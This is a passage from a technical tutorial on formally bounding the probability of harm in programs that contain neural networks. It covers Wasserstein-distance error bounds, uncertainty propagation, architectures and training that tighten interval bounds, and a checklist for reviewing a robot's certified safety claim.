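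A more traditional measure is relative entropy, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) points out that relative entropy can be infinite even when samples from the two distributions look almost identical. For example, if real sensors round to the nearest 0.001 and $Q$ is continuous, the relative entropy of $P$ with respect to $Q$ is infinite, even though rounding changes each reading by at most 0.0005.

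If a function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving probability over a distance $d$ changes $f$ by at most $Ld$. The averages of $f$ under the two distributions therefore satisfy

$$|\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f| \;\le\; L\,W(P,Q).$$

This is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality. It cannot be improved in general because, by the theorem of the same name, $W$ equals the largest difference in averages that a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can produce.

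For the two sensors, $L = \sqrt2$ if distance is Euclidean, because the disagreement changes fastest when the readings move apart by equal amounts. (The earlier constant of 2 applies when distance is the largest change in any coordinate.) The average disagreement under uniform readings is 1/3, and an error of $W = 0.001$ can change it by at most about 0.0014.

### From averages to the probability of harm

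The function that equals 1 on harmful inputs and 0 on safe ones jumps at the boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the inequality does not apply. If $Q$ always produced a disagreement of 0.7499 and $P$ always produced 0.75, the distance between them could be below 0.0001, yet the harm probability would be 0 under $Q$ and 1 under $P$. Any useful bound must therefore account for how much probability $Q$ puts just below the threshold.

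We can replace the jump with a ramp $r$ that rises in a straight line from 0 at $c - \eta$ to 1 at the threshold $c$. Its slope is $1/\eta$, so $r(f(x))$ has Lipschitz constant $L/\eta$, and

$$P(f \ge c) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[r(f)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[r(f)] + \frac{LW}{\eta} \;\le\; Q(f \ge c-\eta) + \frac{LW}{\eta}.$$

The outer steps hold because the ramp is 1 above $c$, 0 below $c - \eta$, and never more than 1. The middle step is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality.

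For the sensors with $W = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the probability of a disagreement of at least 0.70 is 0.090 and the second term is 0.028. The harm probability is therefore at most 0.118, compared with 0.0625 under the assumed distribution. A ramp width of 0.05 is close to the best. Widths of 0.01 and 0.2 give looser bounds of 0.209 and 0.210, because the second term is large at 0.01 and the first term is large at 0.2. Placing the ramp above the threshold gives a lower bound on the harm probability of $Q(f \ge c + \eta) - LW/\eta$, which is 0.012 here.

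The term $Q(f \ge c-\eta)$ still has to be certified, which box splitting can do with the threshold lowered from 0.75 to 0.70. On the 90 × 90 grid, lowering the threshold increases the upper bound on this term from 0.090 to 0.100, so the combined bound rises to 0.129.

Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*, use a related result for linear constraints. If the density of $f$ under $Q$ is at most $\rho$, the harm probability changes by at most

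$$\sqrt{2\rho L W}.$$

The ramp gives the same expression if the analyst keeps $\mathbb{E}_Q[r(f)]$ and picks the best ramp width. Because the error depends on the square root of $W$, halving the error requires $W$ to be four times smaller. For the sensors, where the density at the threshold is 0.5, an error of 0.001 in the harm probability requires $W$ to be about 0.0000007.

### The exact worst case

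To find the distribution within Wasserstein distance $W$ of $Q$ that makes harm most likely, we move probability from safe inputs to their nearest harmful points. We start with the inputs closest to a harmful point and stop when the new distribution is at Wasserstein distance $W$ from $Q$.

Write $d(x, H)$ for the distance from input $x$ to the harmful set $H$. Blanchet and Murthy prove that, if $H$ is closed, the opponent's best result is

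$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\Bigl\{\lambda W + \mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[\max(0,\,1 - \lambda\, d(x,H))\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

This is the dual form used in distributionally robust optimisation, a method for choosing decisions that perform well under every distribution in such a set. It replaces a search over all these distributions with a search over one number, $\lambda$. Every $\lambda$ gives a sound bound, so the analyst can find a good value by sampling and then certify the average only for that value.

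For the sensors, the opponent can afford to move every point within 0.049 of the harmful region, which means every disagreement above 0.681. Their total probability, including the points that were already harmful, is 0.102. The same argument with the harmful and safe sets exchanged gives a lower bound of 0.027. (The upper bound allows readings slightly outside [0, 1], and forbidding them would lower it a little.)

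The ramp is a weaker version of this calculation that sets $\lambda = L/\eta$ and replaces the true distance to harm with the estimate $(c - f(x))/L$, which never exceeds it. For the sensors, the estimate equals the true distance because the disagreement can rise at its maximum rate all the way to the threshold. The only improvement, from 0.118 to 0.102, comes from keeping the average of the ramp and choosing $\eta$ well. The dual is much tighter than the ramp when a network is steep in some distant region and nearly flat near the harmful set, because a global $L$ then makes the estimate much smaller than the true distance.

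The distance to a network's nearest harmful input is hard to compute because finding that input is a nonconvex problem. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, notes that dual reformulations of this kind can be nonconvex. However, a lower bound on the distance is enough. If a verifier proves that no input within distance $R$ of a box is harmful, the box contributes at most its probability times $\max(0, 1 - \lambda R)$.

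The dual can also incorporate more specific knowledge about the error. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends it to several budgets at once, which would let an analyst trust one sensor more than another. Blanchet and Murthy allow other costs, such as the squared distance. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the least average squared distance. It is never smaller than $W$, and it penalises long moves more heavily. If it is at most 0.001 for the sensors, the harm probability is at most 0.074 instead of 0.102.

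### How the error grows through layers and steps

If a step has Lipschitz constant $L$, two input distributions at Wasserstein distance $W$ lead to output distributions at distance at most $LW$. These outputs are the next step's inputs, so the constants multiply, as they do through a network's layers. Over 50 program steps, a constant of 1.1 per step can multiply the error by up to about 117, and a constant of 2 by up to about $10^{15}$.

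Global constants for image classifiers make the result useless. The largest classifier that PROLIP analysed had a bound of $8 \times 10^{14}$. With $W = 0.001$ and a ramp of width 1, the second term is $8 \times 10^{11}$, so we can conclude only that the probability is at most 1. Reducing that term to 0.01 would require a $W$ of about $10^{-17}$. Even the bound of 115 for the handwritten-digit classifier gives a term of 0.115.

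A local Lipschitz constant is smaller than a global one, but it must hold wherever the assumed or true input distribution can put probability. The local constants of Jordan and Dimakis compare only pairs of inputs inside a chosen set, so they don't apply if the true distribution can produce inputs outside that set.

Branches cause a different problem, because a program that brakes on one side of a boundary and accelerates on the other has a jump there. An analyst can avoid propagating the distance through branches by applying the dual to the random draws. The analyst then only needs to know how far a trace must move before the run ends in harm. If a run uses $n$ independent draws and each has a distribution error of $W$, the error for the whole trace is at most $nW$.

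Observations widen the interval further because the error also affects the weights. In the sensor program with the warning lamp, the weight is the first reading, so it is at most 1 and has Lipschitz constant 1. The weight multiplied by the ramp has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1 + L/\eta$, or about 29.3. With $W = 0.001$, the total harmful weight is at most 0.045 + 0.029 = 0.074. The total weight of all runs is at least 0.499, so the posterior harm probability is at most 0.149, compared with 0.118 without the lamp.

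### Pushing a whole distribution forward

A group around Luca Laurenti at Delft University of Technology has developed ways to carry an approximate distribution through a system together with a proved limit on its error. The method of Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, works as follows:

1. Choose a finite set of points and give each one the probability of the region around it. For many standard distributions, a formula gives the 2-Wasserstein error $\theta_d$ of this replacement.
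2. Run the function $f$ on each point $c_k$.
3. Use bound propagation to find numbers $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ such that $\|f(x)-f(c_k)\|^2 \le \alpha_k\|x-c_k\|^2 + \beta_k$ for every $x$.
4. If the input distribution was already uncertain by $\theta$, the output distribution is within $\sqrt{\alpha_{\max}(\theta+\theta_d)^2 + \sum_k \pi_k\beta_k}$ of the new points, where $\pi_k$ is the probability of region $k$.

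The constants $\beta_k$ make the method much better than a global Lipschitz constant. Where $f$ is steep, the analyst can set $\alpha_k$ to 0 and pay a fixed amount $\beta_k$ instead, which costs little if the region is improbable. The table compares the two, along with an estimate of the true error from 500,000 samples:

| System | Steps | Global Lipschitz bound | Refined bound | Estimated error |
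|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (a standard control task) | 10 | 99 | 3.00 | 0.076 |
| Mountain car | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 | 0.068 |
| Neural network layer, 3 dimensions | 50 | 0.356 | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| Four connected water tanks (linear) | 50 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.077 |

The refined bound for the mountain car stops growing because the car's movements are bounded, so the bound may show little more than that the car stays within its range. The bound for the network layer is more informative but still 16 times the estimated error.

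Converting such a radius into a bound on the probability of harm makes the bound much looser. Suppose harm occurs when one coordinate exceeds a threshold, and the coordinate's density is 1 over a stretch below that threshold. By the dual with squared distances, a radius of 0.160 allows the probability of harm to be up to 0.43 higher than under the approximation. Even a radius equal to the estimated error of 0.010 would allow an increase of up to 0.07.

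When a system adds Gaussian noise at every step, each point spreads into a Gaussian and the approximation becomes a Gaussian mixture. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) also allows the noise distribution to be uncertain. If that uncertainty is $\theta_\omega$ and the system has a constant $L < 1$, the radius approaches about $\theta_\omega/(1-L)$ instead of growing without bound.

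In one test, Adams and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons that imitates a pendulum. With errors of 0.001 in both the starting distribution and the noise, the radius after 20 steps was 0.42. Raising the noise error to 0.1 increased the radius to 2.49, whereas raising only the starting error to 0.1 increased it to 0.53. They attribute the growth for this system to the difficulty of computing tight bounds on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

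*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) approximates the output of a network with random weights by a Gaussian mixture and adds up the Wasserstein errors layer by layer. *discretize_distributions* (2025) is a Python tool that replaces Gaussian mixtures with finite sets of points and certifies a bound on the resulting Wasserstein error.

Prattis and colleagues build the mixtures into a controller that plans ahead while keeping the probability of violating a constraint below 1% at each step. Their theorem guarantees this limit for the planned actions if the mixtures are accurate enough. The noise in their experiments has a standard deviation of about 0.03 around each peak. If the controller plans for a violation probability of 0.5% to guarantee one below 1%, their formula requires a Wasserstein error below about 0.000001, far smaller than any radius in the table.

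The experiments used only three points per step. A simulated robot never violated its linear constraint under single-peaked noise, but under two-peaked noise its worst violation averaged 0.07. Prattis and colleagues suggest that three points may be too few, and that replanning at every step also falls outside the theorem. More points help, but the number needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

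### Where the radius comes from

The analyst can sometimes prove that a radius is large enough. Blanchet and Murthy note that when both distributions are generated from the same randomness, the average distance between the paired values is an upper limit on the distance between the distributions. If a manufacturer guarantees that each of two readings is within 0.0007 of the value the model assumes, then $W \le 0.001$. In that case the analyst should use the guarantee directly, because it limits every error and not just the average. No pair of readings can move by more than 0.001, so the disagreement changes by at most 0.0014 and the harm probability is at most 0.063, compared with 0.102 when the same limit applies only to the average error.

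More often the radius comes from data. Given $N$ independent samples of $m$ inputs from a bounded region, with $m$ at least 3, the distance between the samples and the true distribution is at most a constant times $N^{-1/m}$, with a chosen confidence. Kuhn and colleagues explain that no other set of $N$ points can do better in general. If the constant is 1, a million samples give a radius of 0.063 for five inputs and 0.87 for 100. With five inputs, reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.001 takes $10^{10}$ times as many samples.

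Using the samples themselves as $Q$ removes the need to split the input space, which is a large advantage. An ordinary verifier finds a safe distance around each sample, and the average in the dual becomes a plain average over the samples. This would work even for images if the radius were not so large. An analyst who prefers a smooth $Q$ has to add its distance from the samples to the radius.

Knowing the shape of the distribution shrinks the radius much more than collecting data does. If five inputs are Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and only their means are unknown, $W$ is the distance between the estimated and true means. With a million samples, this distance is about 0.002, but a radius of that size does not cover error in the Gaussian assumption. Whether or not the shape is known, the final bound holds only with the confidence attached to the radius, even though the proof about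 the network is certain.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) avoids the radius by covering every distribution with a given mean and covariance. It bounds the average loss over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. If a positive loss means harm and this average is negative, the probability of harm is at most $\varepsilon$. Covering every possible shape makes the bound loose. For the sensors, Chebyshev's inequality gives a worst-case harm probability of 0.296 over distributions with the same mean and covariance.

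### Larger shifts

The sensor bounds loosen quickly as the radius grows:

| Radius $W$ | Upper bound from the simple ramp | Bounds from the dual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.080 | 0.051–0.075 |
| 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.027–0.102 |
| 0.01 | 0.253 | 0–0.196 |
| 0.1 | 0.764 | 0–0.554 |

At a radius of about 0.3 or more, the opponent can make every run harmful, and the bounds are 0 and 1. No method can give tighter bounds than the dual without more information about the error.

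A radius estimated under old conditions also doesn't cover new ones. Even a harmless change to an image can move it a long way in Euclidean distance. Brightening every value in a small colour photograph by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by 0.55, because the photograph has 3,072 values. It is better to write foreseeable changes into the program, for example by drawing a random brightness and applying it to the image. The radius then has to cover only the errors that the program leaves out.

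## Choosing network architectures that keep the bounds tight

The methods so far bound a fixed network. Someone still building the world model can also choose a network that is easier to bound. This works for learned parts of the model, such as the part that predicts how a car responds to its brakes. If the network is the AI system under examination, the bounds proved after replacing it would apply to a different system.

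Sometimes the change doesn't reduce accuracy. On the two diagonal squares of sensor readings, the disagreement never exceeds 0.5, but interval arithmetic on the two-ReLU network gives an upper limit of 1. A network that sorts the two readings and subtracts the smaller from the larger computes the same function. If both readings lie in [0, 0.5], so do the larger and the smaller, and interval arithmetic limits their difference to at most 0.5. It can now prove both squares safe. Most constraints, however, also limit what the network can learn.

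### Monotone networks

The oldest way to make a network monotone is to allow only non-negative weights, for example by training free parameters and using their absolute values. Since ReLU is non-decreasing, the network's output then never decreases when an input increases. If the output should instead decrease as an input increases, the designer flips that input's sign first. Interval arithmetic is then exact on every box, apart from rounding, because the bounds it computes are the network's values at the lowest and highest corners.

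With ordinary ReLUs, such a network can represent only convex functions, as *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains. Suppose braking force rises from 0 to 1 as pedal pressure rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 up to a pressure of 2. A convex curve's value at pressure 1 can't exceed the average of its values at 0 and 2, so the network's error is at least 0.25 somewhere, however many neurons it has.

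Alternating ReLU with its mirror image, $\min(0, z)$, removes this limit. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that four such layers can approximate any monotone function, and that ReLUs with non-positive weights work too if the number of layers is even. The braking curve needs just one mirrored ReLU, since it equals $1 + \min(0, x - 1)$. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) presents another design that can approximate any monotone function. Each of its branches takes the largest of several increasing affine functions and passes it through a monotone network with one input, and the output is the smallest branch value. Interval arithmetic stays exact for all these designs.

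The weights can also have any sign if the developer proves after training that the network is monotonic. The developer penalises negative derivatives during training, then uses a verifier to try to prove that none remain. If the proof fails, the developer trains again with a heavier penalty. Once the proof succeeds, the corner rule is exact, although plain interval arithmetic may not be.

A third design starts with a network $g$ whose derivative with respect to $x_1$ always lies between $-L$ and $L$, and adds $Lx_1$ to its output. The sum $g(x) + Lx_1$ never decreases in $x_1$, and its slope in $x_1$ is at most $2L$, so it can't fit a steeper function.

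Monotonicity is the wrong assumption if the real effect reverses. In a car without anti-lock brakes, pressing the pedal too hard locks the wheels and reduces the braking force. A monotone model can't learn that drop, which may be what causes the harm.

### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A layer that computes $Wx + b$ doesn't stretch Euclidean distances if the largest singular value of $W$ is at most 1. A stack of such layers, with activations that don't stretch distances either, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying the layers' norms usually gives a loose bound on this constant, but the bound can be tight if the matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve every length.

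*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to get orthogonal weight matrices. The first is a penalty on $W^\top W - I$, which pushes the weights towards orthogonality without guaranteeing it. The second is a formula such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which gives an orthogonal matrix for any parameters $\theta$ (in two dimensions, a rotation). The third is an optimiser that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another. Enforcing orthogonality can add little computation. Training on large image sets with the library *Orthogonium* (2026) is about 10% slower than with unconstrained convolutions.

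ReLU fits badly into such a network because it discards negative values. GroupSort, which sorts the neurons' values within small groups, preserves lengths. The sort-and-subtract sensor network is an example with one group of two. Multiplying its layers' norms gives $\sqrt2$, its exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant, while the two-ReLU version gives $2\sqrt2$. GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, although the proof measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate. ReLU networks can do the same if they have residual connections. The question is open for functions with several outputs.

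A small Lipschitz constant helps most where constants multiply, as in loops, and in the Wasserstein bounds. But a small constant means little by itself, because dividing a network's output by 1,000 divides both its constant and every margin by 1,000. Training therefore has to reward large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one photograph. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by a distance of about 0.07 can eliminate it. The constrained network is guaranteed to keep its answer up to a distance of about 0.24.

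The strongest recent results are in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no change up to a given size alters the answer. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 photographs, the paper's network with 256 million parameters reaches 85.0% accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy for changes of Euclidean length up to 0.14. With twice as many parameters and extra generated images, these rise to 92.7% and 81.7%. A small ordinary network reaches about 95% accuracy without any guarantee.

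Constrained networks lose more accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. One with 2 billion parameters has 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-50, with about 26 million parameters, can reach about 80% accuracy.

Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so a transformer needs a modified form of attention to satisfy a Lipschitz constraint. The constraint also makes a model inaccurate where the true function changes faster than the constant allows. Suppose stopping distance rises from 20 to 60 metres as the temperature falls from 1 to −1 °C, a change of 20 metres per degree. A model limited to 5 metres per degree would have to spread the rise over eight degrees, so it would be wrong on one or both sides of freezing.

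### Training with interval bounds in the loss

Certified training changes what the network learns without changing its architecture. At each step, interval arithmetic bounds the scores over a small box around a training example, and the loss is computed from the worst scores those bounds allow. Newer methods combine this with adversarial training, which trains on the worst input that an attack can find. SABR applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box around the input the attack finds, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss.

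Interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds of the common methods, yet it trains the best networks. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to the method's relative smoothness and continuity, which make the loss easier to minimise. De Palma also improves the results by training each network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture.

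In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead retuned existing methods with an automated search. The table gives accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The last column shows the retuned network with the highest certified accuracy in their comparison with earlier work.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Adversarial training only | De Palma | Kaulen and colleagues |
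|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.2 / 1.2 | 81.6 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.2 / 0.0 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 47.2 / 17.4 | 43.9 / 27.6 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 40.3 / 0.0 | 28.6 / 14.1 | – |

The networks in the "adversarial training only" column are De Palma's teacher networks, whose certified accuracy was measured on only the first 500 test images. The teacher in the first row withstood a strong set of attacks on 73% of all test images, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the 500. The network that learned from this teacher through certified training withstood the same attacks on slightly fewer images, 71%, so certified training mainly makes networks easier to verify rather than more robust.

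At 8/255 the tradeoff is severe, and Kaulen and colleagues find that progress has stalled, with the plain interval method still competitive with its successors. ReLU networks may be the wrong choice for perturbations of this size. SortNet, an older design with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a certified accuracy of 40.4% and about the same standard accuracy as De Palma's network.

All the certified-training figures in the table are probably somewhat too high, because both papers tuned their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images, the trade-offs were almost always worse.

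A world model with a few physical inputs may lose less accuracy than an image classifier, but its boxes will usually be much larger than 2/255 of the range. The boxes in the training loss should be about as large as those in the final analysis, since tight bounds on tiny boxes don't guarantee tight bounds on bigger ones. However, this training may flatten the output within each box and blur any real threshold there.

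### Fewer unstable ReLUs

Unstable ReLUs make linear relaxations looser and multiply the number of linear regions. If training reduces the number of unstable ReLUs on a typical box from 30 to 10, the number of possible on/off patterns falls from about a billion to 1,024.

One way to keep the bounds tight is to penalise unstable ReLUs during training. A ReLU is unstable if its input can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. The triangle that encloses its graph then has area $-lu/2$, while the area for a stable ReLU is zero. IBP-R, which De Palma also tested, adds a multiple of the total area to the adversarial loss. Without a teacher, it reached 79.6% accuracy and 60.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255.

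Another way is to prune the network by removing weights or neurons that contribute little and then retraining it. This helps region enumeration directly, because it leaves fewer ReLUs to split on. But a smaller network isn't always easier to certify at a given accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues tried five network sizes on CIFAR-10, and a wide seven-layer network did very well across most trade-offs between accuracy and certifiability.

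A network whose ReLUs are all stable on a box is affine there, so penalizing unstable ReLUs too heavily can keep the network from fitting a nonlinearity in the real system. It's enough for most ReLUs to be stable on the boxes that remain after splitting.

### Narrow interfaces

The designer can also reduce the number of values that pass between the program and the network. If a braking model takes speed, distance and road condition instead of an image, its input space is far easier to split and also easier to specify. Lemesle and colleagues point out that the inputs of a collision-avoidance network have clear physical meanings, while nobody knows how to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

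A sum of smaller networks can sometimes replace a network with several inputs. Cutting each of six inputs into 100 intervals gives $10^{12}$ boxes, while two three-input networks need only two million in total. If the two groups of inputs are independent, the analyst can group each network's results by output value before combining them.

Adding the outputs of separate networks loses interactions between their inputs. If one network handles speed and the other handles rain, their sum can't represent rain mattering more at high speed. A summary can also omit something relevant to harm, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at the car. The program should then represent the missing information as a random draw from a distribution fitted to data.

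### What interval arithmetic can and cannot capture

In principle, networks with tight interval bounds can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any such function and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network on which interval arithmetic gives the function's range over every box in the region to within that tolerance.

Slicing the function horizontally shows how this can work. With $z = x_1 - x_2$, the sensors' disagreement equals

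$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \min\bigl(0.1,\; \text{ReLU}(z - k/10) + \text{ReLU}(-z - k/10)\bigr).$$

Each minimum takes one more ReLU, so the network has 30 ReLUs in two hidden layers. Interval arithmetic still treats the two ReLUs in a slice as unrelated, but the cap keeps each slice between 0 and 0.1. Only the slice that contains the true maximum can have the wrong upper limit, so the error on any box is below 0.1. The error is zero on the whole unit square and on the two diagonal squares.

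The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but training may not find it. The network may also be enormous, because the number of neurons in the general construction can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

A single hidden layer isn't enough to keep the bounds tight, however wide it is. Suppose one layer of ReLUs computes the disagreement exactly. From the centre of the unit square to the corner (1, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1, so the neurons whose contributions rise must add at least 1 in total. At the opposite corner, (0, 1), these neurons contribute no more than they do at the centre, yet the output is also 1. Interval arithmetic allows the first group to take their highest values while the other neurons keep their values from (0, 1), so the upper limit is at least 2, twice the true maximum. If the network is only accurate to within $\delta$, the limit is still at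 least $2 - 3\delta$.

In 2021 the same three researchers proved a similar result for classifiers. For any radius below half the spacing between data points, there is a finite dataset on which interval arithmetic can't certify any network with one hidden layer as correct within that radius of every point. They also proved that for any network that classifies three points, whatever its depth, there is a valid robustness specification that interval arithmetic can't prove.

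This doesn't contradict the 2020 theorem, which fixes the tolerance first and then chooses a network, so errors smaller than the tolerance can remain. In the sliced network, if $z$ lies within 0.05 of zero, the disagreement is at most 0.05, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.1. The impossibility results also concern only a single pass over each box. An analyst can still make the error as small as they like by splitting the boxes.

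Tighter relaxations help only partly. Baader, Müller, Mao and Vechev showed in 2024 that they let ReLU networks represent a wider class of one-input functions with exact bounds. But for some monotone convex functions of two or more inputs, no ReLU network can both represent the function exactly and keep the bounds exact, even under the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. A network may still approximate these functions closely. De Palma notes that tighter relaxations are also harder to train with.

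### When a tight bound misleads

A constraint can narrow the interval and move it away from the truth. Suppose a network receives the difference $z = x_1 - x_2$ between two sensor readings and must learn the disagreement $|z|$, but the designer wrongly assumes that the output never decreases as $z$ increases. If the readings are uniform, the monotone function with the smallest average squared error is $\max(0.268, z)$. This function is exact when the first sensor reads much higher than the second, but it outputs 0.268 whenever the second reads higher, however large the disagreement.

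On the 90 × 90 grid, this model has 231 harmful cells and 45 undecided ones, which gives bounds of 0.0285 and 0.0341, compared with 0.0570 and 0.0681 for the correct network. The constrained model's bounds are half as far apart, and its proof is valid for the model, but the true harm probability of 0.0625 is almost twice its upper bound. An average test score may not reveal the problem, because the missed harmful inputs make up only about 3% of the data.

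A fair comparison of two models has to include model error. If the model's distribution of outcomes is within total variation distance $e$ of the true one, the true harm probability can lie up to $e$ outside either bound, so the full width is the gap between the bounds plus $2e$. An unconstrained model with a gap of 0.06 and an error of 0.01 has a width of 0.08. A constrained model with a gap of only 0.01 but an error of 0.05 does worse, with a width of 0.11. In practice, $e$ usually comes from data and holds only with some confidence.

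### Which networks to constrain

The designer rarely has to constrain every network in the program. A loose bound does little damage if the output hardly affects harm, or if it only chooses between branches with similar risks. The following procedure finds the networks where a constraint is likely to help:

1. Bound the whole program with unconstrained networks and record the gap.
2. For one network at a time, replace its certified output range on each box with the range seen in samples, and compute the gap again. The result isn't a proof, but it shows roughly the most that tighter bounds on that network could achieve.
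3. Where the gap falls a lot, look for a constraint that the real system is known to satisfy, such as a physical law that makes a response monotone.
4. Train the network with and without the constraint, and compare both versions on held-out data, especially on inputs that lead to harm or come close to it.
5. Keep the constraint only if it reduces the gap by more than it increases $2e$.

For the sensors, the answer in step 2 depends on the number of cells. With four squares, exact ranges halve the gap, so a better architecture is worth having. On the 10 × 10 grid, exact ranges don't narrow the gap, so a constraint could only make the model worse, and the analyst should split the cells further instead.

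## Checking a finished end-to-end bound

Suppose a company says that its warehouse robot has a certified harm probability below one in a million per trip. Its program draws five inputs, including the friction of the floor and the distance to the nearest person, and a network uses them to control the brakes. Harm means that the robot stops less than half a metre from a person. A reviewer can check the claim in this order:

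1. Pin down the claim. Find out whether "one in a million" means per trip, per hour or per decision, which input distribution it assumes, and whether it holds with certainty or only at some confidence level.
2. Confirm that the company analysed the program it deploys, with the same weights, number format and harm condition.
3. Ask for a ledger of everything that adds to the upper bound, and check that the entries account for all the probability.
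4. Mark any entry that comes from sampling or from numerical integration without a proved error. One such entry is enough to make the total an estimate.
5. Look for contradictions. For example, harm within 30 steps can't be less likely than harm within 20, a rule that the cruise-control intervals discussed earlier broke.
6. Simulate the program and compare the result with the bound.
7. Repeat the calculation with a second tool, or run a proof checker on it.
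8. Find out how far rounding can move the output of the deployed network.
9. Compare the program with the world.

### An error ledger

All the numbers in this ledger are invented:

| Entry | Harm per million trips | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved harm | 0.10 | Change the robot |
| Undecided boxes | 0.30 | Split further (halving it takes about 16 times as many undecided boxes) |
| Tails cut at 5.5 standard deviations | 0.19 | Cut at 6 instead, which leaves 0.01 |
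| Width of the softmax intervals | 0.04 | Bound the scores more tightly |
| **Subtotal for the assumed distribution** | **0.63** | |
| Error in the input distribution | 4.47 | Limit every error, not just the average |
| **Total** | **5.10** | |

The bound supports the claim only if it leaves out the error in the input distribution. That error adds seven times as much as everything else combined, so a company that omits it can report 0.63 without miscalculating.

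The 4.47 figure is based on a Wasserstein radius of only 0.000001, with every input scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A change of one unit in the inputs moves the stopping distance by at most 1 metre, and the density of the stopping distance near the harm threshold is at most 0.00001 per metre. The square-root formula from the section on Wasserstein distance then gives $\sqrt{2 \times 0.00001 \times 0.000001}$, or 4.47 in a million.

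To bring the total below one in a million, the company would need a radius about 150 times smaller. Reaching that radius would take about $10^{17}$ samples, even if the inputs are Gaussian and only their means are unknown. A guarantee that the inputs are never off by more than 0.01 would help far more, although 0.01 is 10,000 times the current radius. It would limit the shift in stopping distance to 0.01 metres on every trip, which would add at most 0.1 in a million and bring the total to 0.73 in a million. The undecided boxes would then be the largest entry.

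### What a simulation can reveal

A simulation draws from the assumed distribution, so the reviewer should compare its estimate with the subtotal. If the estimate lies outside the certified interval by more than sampling error can explain, the bound or the simulator is wrong, or they describe different programs.

An estimate inside the interval proves much less. If the bound is right, the most likely number of harmful trips in a million simulated trips is zero. But zero would also have a 13% chance if the true rate were two in a million, three times the subtotal.

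If the true harm probability is $p$, the probability that all $n$ independent runs are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$, so showing that harm is rarer than one in a million takes about three million runs, all harmless. Even if the true rate is 0.63 in a million, there is an 85% chance that at least one of three million runs is harmful. If exactly one is, the reviewer would have needed 4.7 million runs to show the same limit. The reviewer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because continuing until the result looks good invalidates the confidence level.

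The reviewer can test the software better by changing the harm condition so that harm is common. If the sensor program reports harm at a disagreement of 0.25 instead of 0.75, the exact probability is 0.5625, and 10,000 runs estimate it to within about 0.01. A bug that affects both thresholds is much easier to detect at the lower threshold. The reviewer can also run the deployed network on random points from boxes that the proof certifies as safe, since one harmful output would refute the proof.

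### When to simulate and when to certify

Three million runs take 50 minutes on one processor if each takes a millisecond, and 35 days if each takes a second. Supporting a limit of one in a billion takes a thousand times as long. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs, whereas certification gets harder as inputs are added. On the ACAS Xu networks with five uniform inputs, box splitting still left a gap of at least 2,000 in a million after an hour. For systems like these, supporting a limit of one in a million takes much less computation by simulation than by certification.

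Certification is better when there are few inputs and harm lies far out in the tails, because a few large boxes can then cover nearly all the likely inputs. It is also easier to update when the input distribution changes, because the verdict on each box doesn't depend on that distribution and the analyst only has to recompute the boxes' probabilities.

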